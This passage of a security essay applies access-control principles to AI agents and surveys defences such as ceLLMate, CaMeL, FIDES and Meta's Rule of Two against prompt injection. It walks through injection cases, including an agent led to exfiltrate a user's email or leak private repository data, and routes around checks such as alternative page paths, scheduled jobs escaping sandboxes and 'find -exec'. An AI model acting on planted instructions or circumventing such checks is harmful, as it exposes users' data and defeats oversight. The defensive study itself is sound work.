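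Zero trust also falls short of the 1975 rule, because the standard describes granting access for a session. Within that session, the application still has to check each invoice the user requests, and the decision to admit the user can become outdated. OWASP's figures are weak evidence about whether zero trust works, because they mostly concern checks inside applications, after the network has let the user in.

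The standard describes designs but does not measure their effect on break-ins. An organization could test this by giving security testers control of one employee's laptop before and after adopting the standard, and comparing what they could reach from it. This would be a better test than counting the organizations that have adopted the standard, since they often improve their login systems and monitoring at the same time.

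### Where to check an agent

An AI agent's action passes through several layers of software, and a designer can put the check at any of them. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps, and that finding or creating the right layer is the main difficulty in applying complete mediation to agents. The layers differ in how much information the checker receives. Suppose a browser agent or an email agent is about to delete a message:

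| Place of the check | What the checker receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse click | A position on the screen | The same position means something else on another page |
| Tool call | The tool's name and details, such as the message's number | Works only if each tool has a narrow, known effect |
| Operating system | The program, and the file or network address it is using | Does not show the purpose, or the contents of an encrypted connection |
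| Web request | The web address, the type of request and often the data sent | Covers only web traffic, and somebody has to record what each request means |

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed how easily an agent can get around rules about browser actions. They considered a real attack in which text on a GitHub page told an agent to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site, and send it to the attacker. When they stopped the agent from opening Hacker News directly, it could still reach the site by searching for it and clicking on the result. There are too many routes to the same page for anyone to list and block them all.

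Meng and colleagues therefore check HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser normally has to send such a request before the website changes anything. On GitLab, for example, a particular type of request to a particular address always adds a new login key to the user's account, wherever the button is on the screen.

ceLLMate identifies what each request does by using an "agent sitemap", a list that links a website's requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to publish one, along with a set of ready-made policies. A language model chooses the policies for a task based only on the user's instructions, and the user confirms the choice. A browser extension then checks every request against the chosen policies. In tests on 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks,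 three models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time.

A $50 purchase limit is awkward to enforce even at this layer. On Amazon, the order request doesn't include the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page and remember it. If the agent increases the quantity and orders before the page updates, the extension checks an old total. Meng and colleagues slow the agent down to reduce this risk, but a complete solution needs the website's cooperation. An agent could also place two $49 orders, so the extension can count orders and refuse the second.

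To test enforcement, they assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They replaced the agent with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, for example by deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Like Fokou's test, this one did not rely on a model being deceived. But it covered only one website, and every attack needed an action that the policies prohibited. A hijacked agent could still have posted a harmful comment on an issue.

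The checks added about 1 second to a series of page visits that took 13.9 seconds without them, and about 2 seconds when the sitemap was three times as long. The delay would hardly matter for most agents, because they spend much longer waiting for the model.

ceLLMate does not fully meet Anderson's conditions. The extension does not check WebSockets, a separate kind of connection that some websites use to send live updates. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user may be no better protected than without ceLLMate. Another browser extension could interfere with the checks, but Meng and colleagues assume that none does. Building the checks into the browser would remove the need for that assumption, but someone would have to maintain a modified browser or persuade the browser's maker to include them. Checks outside the browser, such as a firewall, are harder to circumvent but usually cannot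 distinguish one GitLab action from another.

The need for sitemaps may be the larger obstacle. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and every change to a website may require an update. Websites could instead offer agents a set of narrow tools, such as "place order", and check those. Meng and colleagues think this would take much longer to spread, but the checker would get a clear description of each action instead of having to reconstruct one from web traffic.

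### One permitted call, many unchecked actions

A checker can examine every tool call an agent makes and still miss most of what the agent does. Suppose a coding agent has a tool that runs commands, and it asks to run a project's tests. The request is reasonable, so the checker allows it. But the tests are a program, and an attacker may have added a line that reads the user's login keys and sends them to another computer. The checker examines only the tool call that starts the tests, not the hundreds of files and several network connections that the tests may then open.

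Whether mediation is complete depends on what counts as an access. For a tool that looks up the weather, the call and its effect are practically the same, so checking the call is enough. The effect of a general-purpose tool depends on a program that the checker may never have examined, so a check on the call may not cover it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* places agents on a scale from those with no tools, through those with a known set, to those that can use arbitrary tools. Rules about tool calls become less informative along that scale, since nobody can describe in advance what an arbitrary tool will do.

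Reading the command more carefully does not solve this, because "run the tests" is the same command whether the test files are harmless or malicious. A checker could inspect the files too, but they may load other files or download more code while they run. No checker can predict what every program will do.

The operating system is better placed to stop the theft, because a program normally has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. If the tests run in a sandbox that contains only the project's files, the kernel refuses to open the login keys, whatever led the program to request them. The restriction must also cover any other programs the tests start. If the tests can use a scheduling service outside the sandbox to run a program an hour later, that program may run with all the user's privileges, long after the agent has finished.

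The kernel has too little information for other decisions. It can check whether a program may send data to GitHub, but not whether the user wanted to publish a particular file there, and encryption hides what the program sends. The tool call may contain the missing detail if the agent uses a narrow tool that names both the file and the destination. An agent that runs arbitrary code therefore usually needs checks at both layers. The operating system limits which files and addresses the code can reach, and actions that depend on the user's intention, such as publishing a file, go through narrow tools outside the sandbox. This works only if the sandbox holds no GitHub password or key, because otherwise the code could publish the file without using the tool.

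## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

When an agent calls a narrow publishing tool, a checker can see which file the agent is trying to publish and where, but not who asked for it. The call would be the same whether the request came from the user or from a stranger, in a document that the agent read.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler stored statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing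 records.

The customer had no right to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It should have used its own authority for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging file, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to apply. Making the compiler reject the billing file by name would have left every other sensitive file in the directory exposed. Tymshare let programs switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. The customer would then have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

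An agent misled by a document is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. If a stranger's email makes an agent forward invoices, a check of the agent's identity and permissions finds nothing wrong, because the agent has logged in properly and has the right to read invoices and send mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized.

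Tickets alone help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email together and can't reliably identify which of them led to a particular tool call, so other software has to keep track. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks and formally relates this to information-flow integrity, which limits how untrusted data may influence trusted data and actions.

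### Labels that travel with the data

An ordinary access check controls whether a program can get data, but not what the program does with it afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted to control data after its release, which they called "putting strings on information". For example, someone who gives a tax adviser their income figures does not want the adviser to pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists.

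Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as programs copy and combine it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a trust label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read the data. If a program makes z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

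The symbol ⊔, called a join, means the result takes the stricter label in each respect. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both x and y may read the result, z. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a sales report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a customer's email. Only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two, and the summary is untrusted because the customer could have written anything in the email.

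Software checks the labels before each tool call. Under a "trusted action" policy, a tool may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to call it or the details that matter, such as the recipient of a payment. Under a "permitted flow" policy, data may go only to people on its list of readers. Permitted flow keeps the invoices from the attacker but does not stop an injection, since the attacker could still make the agent send Bob something misleading.

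These rules are hard to apply to models because nobody can say precisely which parts of a model's input shaped its output. The cautious approach is to give the output the labels of everything the model has read, so after one untrusted email, everything the agent does is labeled untrusted. Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo. It completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20% of the Slack tasks, down from 93.3%.

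In 2023, Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planner's input stays trusted, so it can keep working.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind, combines Willison's two models with labels. Suppose a user types "send the report to the address in the meeting notes". The planning model receives only those words and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form might be:

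```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Which address should get the report?", notes)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(address, report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes without showing them to the planner and passes them to the reading model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with a record that it came from the notes. CaMeL's developers call such records capabilities, although they are labels on data, not Hardy's tickets. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email.

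Suppose someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the agent to send the payroll file to Eve. Only the reading model receives that sentence, and that model can't open or send anything. The program has no line that fetches the payroll file, and nothing in the notes can add one.

The attacker can still try to change a value. If the sentence names Eve as the report's recipient, the reading model may return her address, and only the policy would stop the program from sending her the report. A sensible policy might allow the email if the user typed the address or if the recipient is already allowed to read the report. If the notes name Bob, who is on the report's list of readers, the email goes out without asking for confirmation. Eve isn't on the list, so the interpreter can block the email or, as TechSpot explains in its account of CaMeL, ask the user to confirm it. *CaMeLoT* (2026),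 which extends CaMeL, describes the separation of the two models as the defence against attacks on the agent's steps, and the labels as the defence against attacks on its data.

If the notes name a new client who isn't on the list, the user gets the same question he would get about Eve. His request relied on the notes for the address, and the interpreter has no other evidence of what he wanted.

A planner that writes the whole program in advance has to write code for results it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at what a tool returns and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the planner needed a full description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper describes providing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. Planning in advance is harder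 for agents that work through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program with loops and branches before any screenshot exists, and a separate model then looks at the screen and answers the program's queries. The planner has to include a branch for every situation the program should handle, such as an unexpected login page.

### FIDES and plans that change along the way

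FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. The planner sees a tool's result directly if the result's labels are no stricter than those on the data the planner has already read. Otherwise the software stores the result in a named variable, which the planner can pass to other tools without reading it. In the meeting notes example, the outcome is much the same as with CaMeL.

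The two designs differ more when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose the user says, "Read my last three emails, and if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES's planner can have the reading model answer a yes-or-no question about the emails, then read the answer. Software restricts the answer to those two words, so an email cannot pass written instructions to the planner. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and names into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

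Costa and colleagues built this idea into the labels. A label can record how much information a value can carry, ranging from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. The attacker can still choose the answer, and so can put an unwanted meeting in the calendar. Ten yes-or-no answers can steer the agent along any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths, so a policy that accepts single answers should also limit how many the agent may use.

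The planner may also open a variable and read all of it. Everything it does afterwards is untrusted, and the policies may stop it from finishing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension by the FIDES team and others that makes this less common. FIDES's planner isn't given the policies and sometimes opens a variable needlessly. Prudentia's planner is given both the policies and the labels, and it has to justify opening a variable and list what it plans to do next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them count as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

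### Simpler designs and Meta's Rule of Two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow one rule: untrusted text that an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any harmful action. With these designs, many agents don't need an interpreter or a system of labels.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
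|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer | Get its own document misclassified |
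| Dual LLM | A planner handles values that a model without tools has extracted | Make an extracted value wrong |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Make a value in the program wrong |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Affect the query |

Context minimization addresses hostile text in the user's own prompt, which the other five largely do not address. A user may paste such text from a website without noticing it.

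Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they advise developers to build agents for limited jobs. A customer-service agent that can only fetch an order link or point to one of two settings pages needs just the action-selector pattern. The software engineering agent was among the most open-ended of the ten applications they examined, and only the dual LLM pattern suited it.

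Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is coarser still. It allows an agent any two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. An email agent could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, by having no access to the real inbox, or by sending new mail only to trusted recipients or after someone approves the draft.

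The meeting-notes request needs all three properties, because other people wrote the notes, the report is private and the agent has to send mail. The Rule of Two therefore requires someone to supervise the request every time, whereas CaMeL would interrupt the user only if the address failed the policy. However, a developer can apply the Rule of Two by reading a list of the agent's tools, without labelling any data.

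Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. The agent might search the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. This loss must be permanent because any hostile text from the web is still in the agent's input.

An agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads hostile text and can communicate. Almeida similarly objected that an attacker could use OpenSSH's unprivileged process as a relay. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against spam, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes, and that a design following it can still fail if users approve warnings without reading them.

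### Test results and costs

In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a GPT-4o agent without protection, and none succeeded when it used FIDES with its policies. When they turned the policy checks off and the planner opened variables freely, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough to stop every attack.

The protection reduced the share of tasks completed from about 82% for the unprotected agent to 52% for FIDES with policies, with each environment weighted by its number of tasks. An ordinary agent under the same policies completed 41%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, whose names it sometimes confused. With o1, which is better at multi-step reasoning, FIDES did better, and its average lead over an ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

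Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons flatter the unprotected agent. In practice, many agents ask for approval before every action with consequences, so a fair test should count the approvals. They did this on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a 2025 model:

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
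| The same agent, asking only when labels fail the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

These figures are averages over five runs without attacks. All four agents completed about the same share of tasks when a person was available to approve actions, so labels saved work without reducing task completion. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would approve every legitimate action and stop every harmful one.

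Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent comments or votes on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted Prudentia. With every model, Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because planted text did not interfere with its planner. But these tasks are about as favourable to the design as possible, since an agent can post a comment or vote without reading what strangers have written.

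The published evidence on CaMeL is less consistent. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES, put the loss of completed tasks at up to 30%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and reran it on AgentDojo as a comparison for its own competing system. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw's system. Since CaMeL depends heavily on good descriptions of tool outputs, its completion rate may reflect the adaptation as much as the design. The attack result is less sensitive to the adaptation, although a program that stops early also gives an attacker fewer chances.

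*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) suggests that the restrictions can take a different form from CaMeL's. Its system, TACIT, controls flows with a programming language's type system, so the agent can work in an ordinary loop without a separate planner. TACIT and CaMeL completed similar shares of AgentDojo tasks.

The amount of computing needed depends on how often the agent has to consult the reading model. Costa and colleagues had not optimized FIDES, which sent each question separately, adding delay and using more text. Prudentia and the ordinary agent both took about six turns per GitLab task on WASP, where Prudentia had little to read.

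Information-flow control has also begun to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. They address an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. A stranger opened an issue in a public repository, asking the assistant to post information from a private repository in a comment. A secrecy label on the private repository would block that comment because the public is not among the repository's permitted readers.

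### What the guarantee covers

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes CaMeL's guarantee as deterministic: untrusted data cannot silently take over commands, because the system tracks where each piece of data came from. This is accurate if we read "commands" strictly. Hostile text cannot add a tool call to CaMeL's program or supply a value where the policy requires a trusted one. Where the policy restricts who may receive data, the agent cannot pass that data to a tool that would send it to anyone else. These limits hold however the attacker words the text and however easily it misleads the model that reads it, provided that the interpreter, tools, labels and policies are correct and the planner has read nothing hostile.

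Like Progent's rules, FIDES's guarantee does not make the content true. If an email causes the reading model to return an empty summary, FIDES will still send that summary to the right person. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed text, so their figure of zero doesn't mean that hostile text had no effect. TACIT's one recorded failure on AgentDojo also changed only text. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had added praise for a different hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and the benchmark counted the mention as a successful attack.

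Secrets can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent emails the auditor only if a confidential figure exceeds a million. Even if the email contains nothing secret, anyone who sees it arrive learns something about the figure. FIDES does not prevent this, because Costa and colleagues judged that a stricter rule would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, argues in response that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are for a language model. It adds that an attacker could use this kind of leak to extract secrets efficiently.

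Policies and labels can also be wrong. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore depended on a list of known attacks, which scenario-independent assurance is supposed to avoid. A company would have to mark every field that an outsider could write to, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks as a result. Secrecy labels can be wrong too. In testing FIDES, the researchers assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, but one of them may have forwarded it.

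Both CaMeL and FIDES also trust the planner. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, an agent could send data out if the recipients were allowed to read it or if no untrusted data had influenced the decision to send it. An agent that had read only the user's request could therefore send anything to anyone, even if it had misunderstood the request or was pursuing aims of its own. The labels thus reduce the reach of whoever wrote the meeting notes far more than the reach of the planner. Requiring every recipient to be a permitted reader would limit the planner as well, but it would interrupt the user whenever he wanted to share a file with someone new.

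### Instructions that the agent is supposed to follow

An agent cannot plan some tasks from the user's request alone. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by whether the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. They found 20 tasks where the calls do, making up 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, about 43% of the Slack tasks and about 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES's planner has read the file, the planner's input is untrusted, so the policy refuses the payment. Costa and colleagues describe such failures as intended.

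A planner may also guess at information it isn't allowed to read. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o couldn't read the transaction descriptions, which were hidden in variables, so it judged by the amounts, decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success and the agent broke no policy, but it acted on less information than the user would have wanted.

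Christodorescu and colleagues point out that following new instructions is often part of what makes an agent useful. An agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, and people install add-ons that consist largely of instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers do this constantly and manage the risk by checking where each script comes from, whether anyone has altered it and what it may access. A website's owner also decides which scripts to include, whereas an agent's user often gives a vague request and expects the agent to find the rest of the instructions. Nobody has chosen those instructions in advance, and the agent's software often cannot tell who wrote them.

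Even a reliable record of the author would not always be enough. Suppose an email arrives from a supplier's address that reads, "Please pay this invoice to our new account," and gives the number. The agent should use the new account if the supplier has changed banks, but not if a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The words, the sender and the labels may be identical in both cases, so any filter, policy or model that considers only those must give the same answer to both, even if the model was trained to resist injections. A harmful message also need not contain an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* treats malicious data as a separate kind of attack, with examples such as a false value in a payment or a malicious software package that the agent installs.

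If the agent asks the user to endorse the email, the user has to judge it from the same text the agent read. A careless endorsement can also approve too much, such as an eleventh item that an attacker has slipped into a list of ten tasks. To find out whether the supplier or a thief wrote the email, someone has to consult a source that the email's author does not control, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. A payment policy can require that call whenever an account number changes, though this will delay payments to some honest suppliers.

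## Refusing access by default

The 1975 rule of fail-safe defaults is to refuse every access unless it has been explicitly allowed. A company follows the same rule when it holds every payment to a new account until someone has phoned the supplier. The rule matters most for requests that nobody anticipated, because the default is then the only decision anyone has made.

### Why the two kinds of mistake differ

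Saltzer and Schroeder credited the rule to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block access, and somebody who needs the object soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access and goes unnoticed in normal work.

Suppose an administrator has to decide which of 1,000 shared folders a new contractor may open, and she overlooks 20. The contractor needs 15 of those 20 for his job. The other five hold salary records, which he should never see.

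| Default | The 15 folders he needs | The 5 salary folders |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Closed by mistake, and he complains | Closed, as they should be |
| Allow | Open, as they should be | Open by mistake, and nobody complains |

Refusing by default causes 15 mistakes here, while allowing by default causes only five. But the 15 don't last long, because the contractor discovers each one when he tries to open the folder. If he needs each folder on one working day in five, the chance that he hasn't tried a particular one after 20 working days is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If access is allowed by default, the salary folders stay open until someone audits the list or goes looking for salaries.

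This argument assumes that people use the access often. If one of the 15 folders holds the instructions for restoring a crashed server, the contractor may not discover the mistake until a server crashes, perhaps two years later. The argument also assumes that the administrator makes narrow corrections. If she responds to complaints by giving the contractor access to all 1,000 folders, she exposes the salaries anyway.

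Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the program that checks access to follow the same order. Such a program can start with the answer "no" and change it to "yes" only after every test has passed. If an error interrupts the tests, the answer is still "no".

### The Windows XP firewall

When a vendor changes a default, much the same product runs under the old default and the new one, which is closer to an experiment than most evidence about security. An early example is the Windows XP firewall, which controls what network traffic may enter the computer. According to Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004), earlier versions of XP had a firewall that was off by default. Service Pack 2, an update released in August 2004, replaced it with one that dropped incoming traffic unless the computer had requested it or someone had listed an exception. *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a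 notice from the US agency CISA, states that the new firewall was on in almost all configurations.

In November 2004, the company Avantgarde published *Automated “Bots” Overtake PCs Without Firewalls Within 4 Minutes*, a test of six kinds of computer that it had connected to the internet for two weeks. It counted 305,955 attacks. According to The Register (2004), the Windows XP machine with the older Service Pack 1 received 341 attacks an hour, and the one with Service Pack 2 received 3.4.

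A hundredfold difference is plausible, because an automated attack that gets no answer moves on to another machine. But the test compared single machines and counted attacks, most of which fail. Information Security News reported that the successful attacks used weak passwords and two flaws that Microsoft had patched long before. Service Pack 2 also included earlier security fixes, so it might have stopped some of these attacks even with the firewall off.

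Evidence from the wider internet is harder to interpret. The security company Symantec found fewer computers controlled by bots, programs that let an attacker use other people's machines. Its report, quoted in CRN's *Symantec*, credited Service Pack 2 "along with other mitigation measures". In Route Fifty's *Finally, some headway in the battle for Internet security?* (2005), a Symantec director also mentioned better-educated users and internet providers that were shutting down bot networks. Symantec's previous report had shown that the number of infected computers a day jumped from fewer than 2,000 to more than 30,000, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

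*Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (Keizer, 2006) reported data from Microsoft's tool for removing malicious software. After Microsoft adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, Windows XP Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of the cleaned machines and the two earlier versions of XP for 63%. The Microsoft manager who wrote the analysis did not attribute the whole difference to the update. He thought people who had installed it were also more likely to receive automatic patches and less likely to open dangerous attachments.

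The firewall could not stop malicious programs that users let in through email and web pages. Avantgarde's test left these out, although they were the most common way computers were compromised. Symantec counted 4,496 new worms and viruses for Windows in the first half of 2004 and 7,360 in the second, so attackers had not lost interest. These totals don't show whether the firewall led attackers to change their methods.

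### Office macros from the internet

The evidence is much clearer that attackers changed methods after Microsoft restricted macros, which are small programs stored inside Office documents. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade people to click a button that ran them. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet. Users can still run them, but they must first save the file and remove a mark from it, according to the Irish government's cyber security centre (NCSC Ireland, 2022).

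The main figures come from Proofpoint, a company that sells email security. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175%. NCSC Ireland observed a similar change of methods but gave no figures. Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than infections, so its data can't show how many people the new default protected.

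Attackers began to move away from macros before Microsoft's block was fully in place. Microsoft had announced the block for an older type of macro in October 2021 and for the main type in February 2022. The Record reported that Microsoft withdrew the second change that July, after some customers complained, and soon reinstated it. By early 2023, macros had almost disappeared from the campaigns covered in Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023).

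Container files appealed to attackers because of how Office blocks macros. Windows puts a label called the Mark of the Web on a downloaded file, and Office blocks the file's macros if it finds the label. Proofpoint explains that a downloaded container has the label but the document inside it does not. Office therefore did not block the document's macros. Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected this failure, because the rule specified what to block rather than what to allow.

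Attackers also tried files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM X-Force, a security research team, saw large OneNote campaigns in the first three months of 2023 and very few afterwards. It thought the drop was probably due to Microsoft blocking dangerous embedded files in April. Each of these blocks made attackers do more work, but Microsoft was still blocking one method of attack at a time.

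### Public access to Amazon storage

Amazon's S3 service keeps customers' files in "buckets". These were already private by default, but their owners could make them public by mistake in several ways. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba and found potentially sensitive data in 10.6% of the public ones. The researchers also set up 35 vulnerable Amazon buckets. Strangers began probing these within 24 hours, but Amazon took four months to warn the researchers.

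In April 2023 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, turned on a second barrier, Block Public Access, for every new bucket (AWS, 2023). An owner now has to remove this barrier before any other setting can make the bucket public. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), buckets created through the company's website had come with the barrier since 2018, so the new default affected only new buckets that customers created in other ways. It did not change existing buckets.

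Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, published later figures in *State of Cloud Security*. The barrier covered 52% of Datadog customers' buckets in October 2022 and 72% a year later, and the 2024 edition reported 79%. But the share of buckets that were actually public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in the year Microsoft made a similar change.

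Amazon's flat figure does not prove that the new default failed. Some public buckets are public on purpose, and many of the others may date from before the change. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper reports that the default doesn't cover those older buckets and that use of the barrier is levelling off. Datadog also warned that its customers are probably more careful than average, and attributed part of the earlier rise to greater awareness of the problem.

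A fairer test would compare buckets created just before and just after April 2023, and count those that were public by mistake. Datadog compared servers of different ages for another Amazon setting, one that makes a server's credentials harder to steal. In 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced the setting, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. By then, Amazon had made it the default for some new servers.

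Datadog reports that most cloud incidents now begin with stolen passwords or keys. This could reflect a move away from open storage buckets, but without comparable figures from before 2023, it could equally have been true all along.

### When refusing is the dangerous failure

Refusing access can do harm. A locked emergency exit, for example, can kill people. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this, and counted preventing an authorized person from using a system as a security violation in its own right. Their 1975 term "fail-safe" refers to denying access by default, but makers of electric door locks use it for a lock that opens when the power fails. They call a lock that stays shut "fail-secure."

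To choose a default, let q be the chance that an unforeseen request is one the system ought to refuse. Let H be the harm from allowing such a request, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing does less expected harm if

qH > (1 − q)C

In the folder example, q is 5/20, or 0.25, so refusing is better if wrongly opening a folder does more than three times as much harm as wrongly closing one. When someone pushes on an exit door from inside a burning building, q is close to zero and C is the loss of a life, but when someone pulls on the same door from the street at night, q is much higher and C is small. A door that opens freely from inside and stays locked from outside suits both cases.

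Refusing access by default is harder with medical records because the same request could come from a doctor treating an emergency or from one who is snooping. An unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where no doctor has permission to open his record, but giving every doctor access to every record would make snooping easy. Many hospitals let a doctor override the refusal by giving a reason, which the system logs for someone to review. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of rule a "prescript". People must follow it before gaining access, and it discourages abuse by making them consider whether they need that access. It works on doctors because they can lose their jobs, but it would do little to restrain an attacker with a stolen password or an AI agent that can produce a plausible reason for any request.

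Attackers can exploit a system that refuses every request when its checker crashes, because crashing the checker shuts the system down. OpenSSH's developers accepted a similar risk when they made the server stop if its filter fails. That is probably the right choice for a login server, since an outage is visible and can be fixed, while the theft of a file can't be undone.

With an agent, a refusal may also come halfway through a job. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's website to a new server. It switches off the old server, but the checker then refuses its request to start the new one. The website is now down, though it would have stayed online if the checker had allowed both steps or refused both. A safer design checks the whole sequence before the first step, or keeps the old server running until the new one works.

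### Allowed and forbidden lists for agents

A coding agent runs commands on a programmer's computer. If the programmer forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with `find . -delete`, `git clean` or a few lines of Python. He will probably learn of a method he forgot to forbid when the agent uses it to delete his files. If he allows only `ls`, `git status` and a spell checker, anything else is blocked the first time the agent tries it, and he can decide whether to allow it.

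A list of allowed commands protects against commands its author forgot, but not against commands the author misunderstood. For example, `find` looks like a search tool, but its `-exec` option can run any other program, so allowing `find` without restricting its options allows every other program too.

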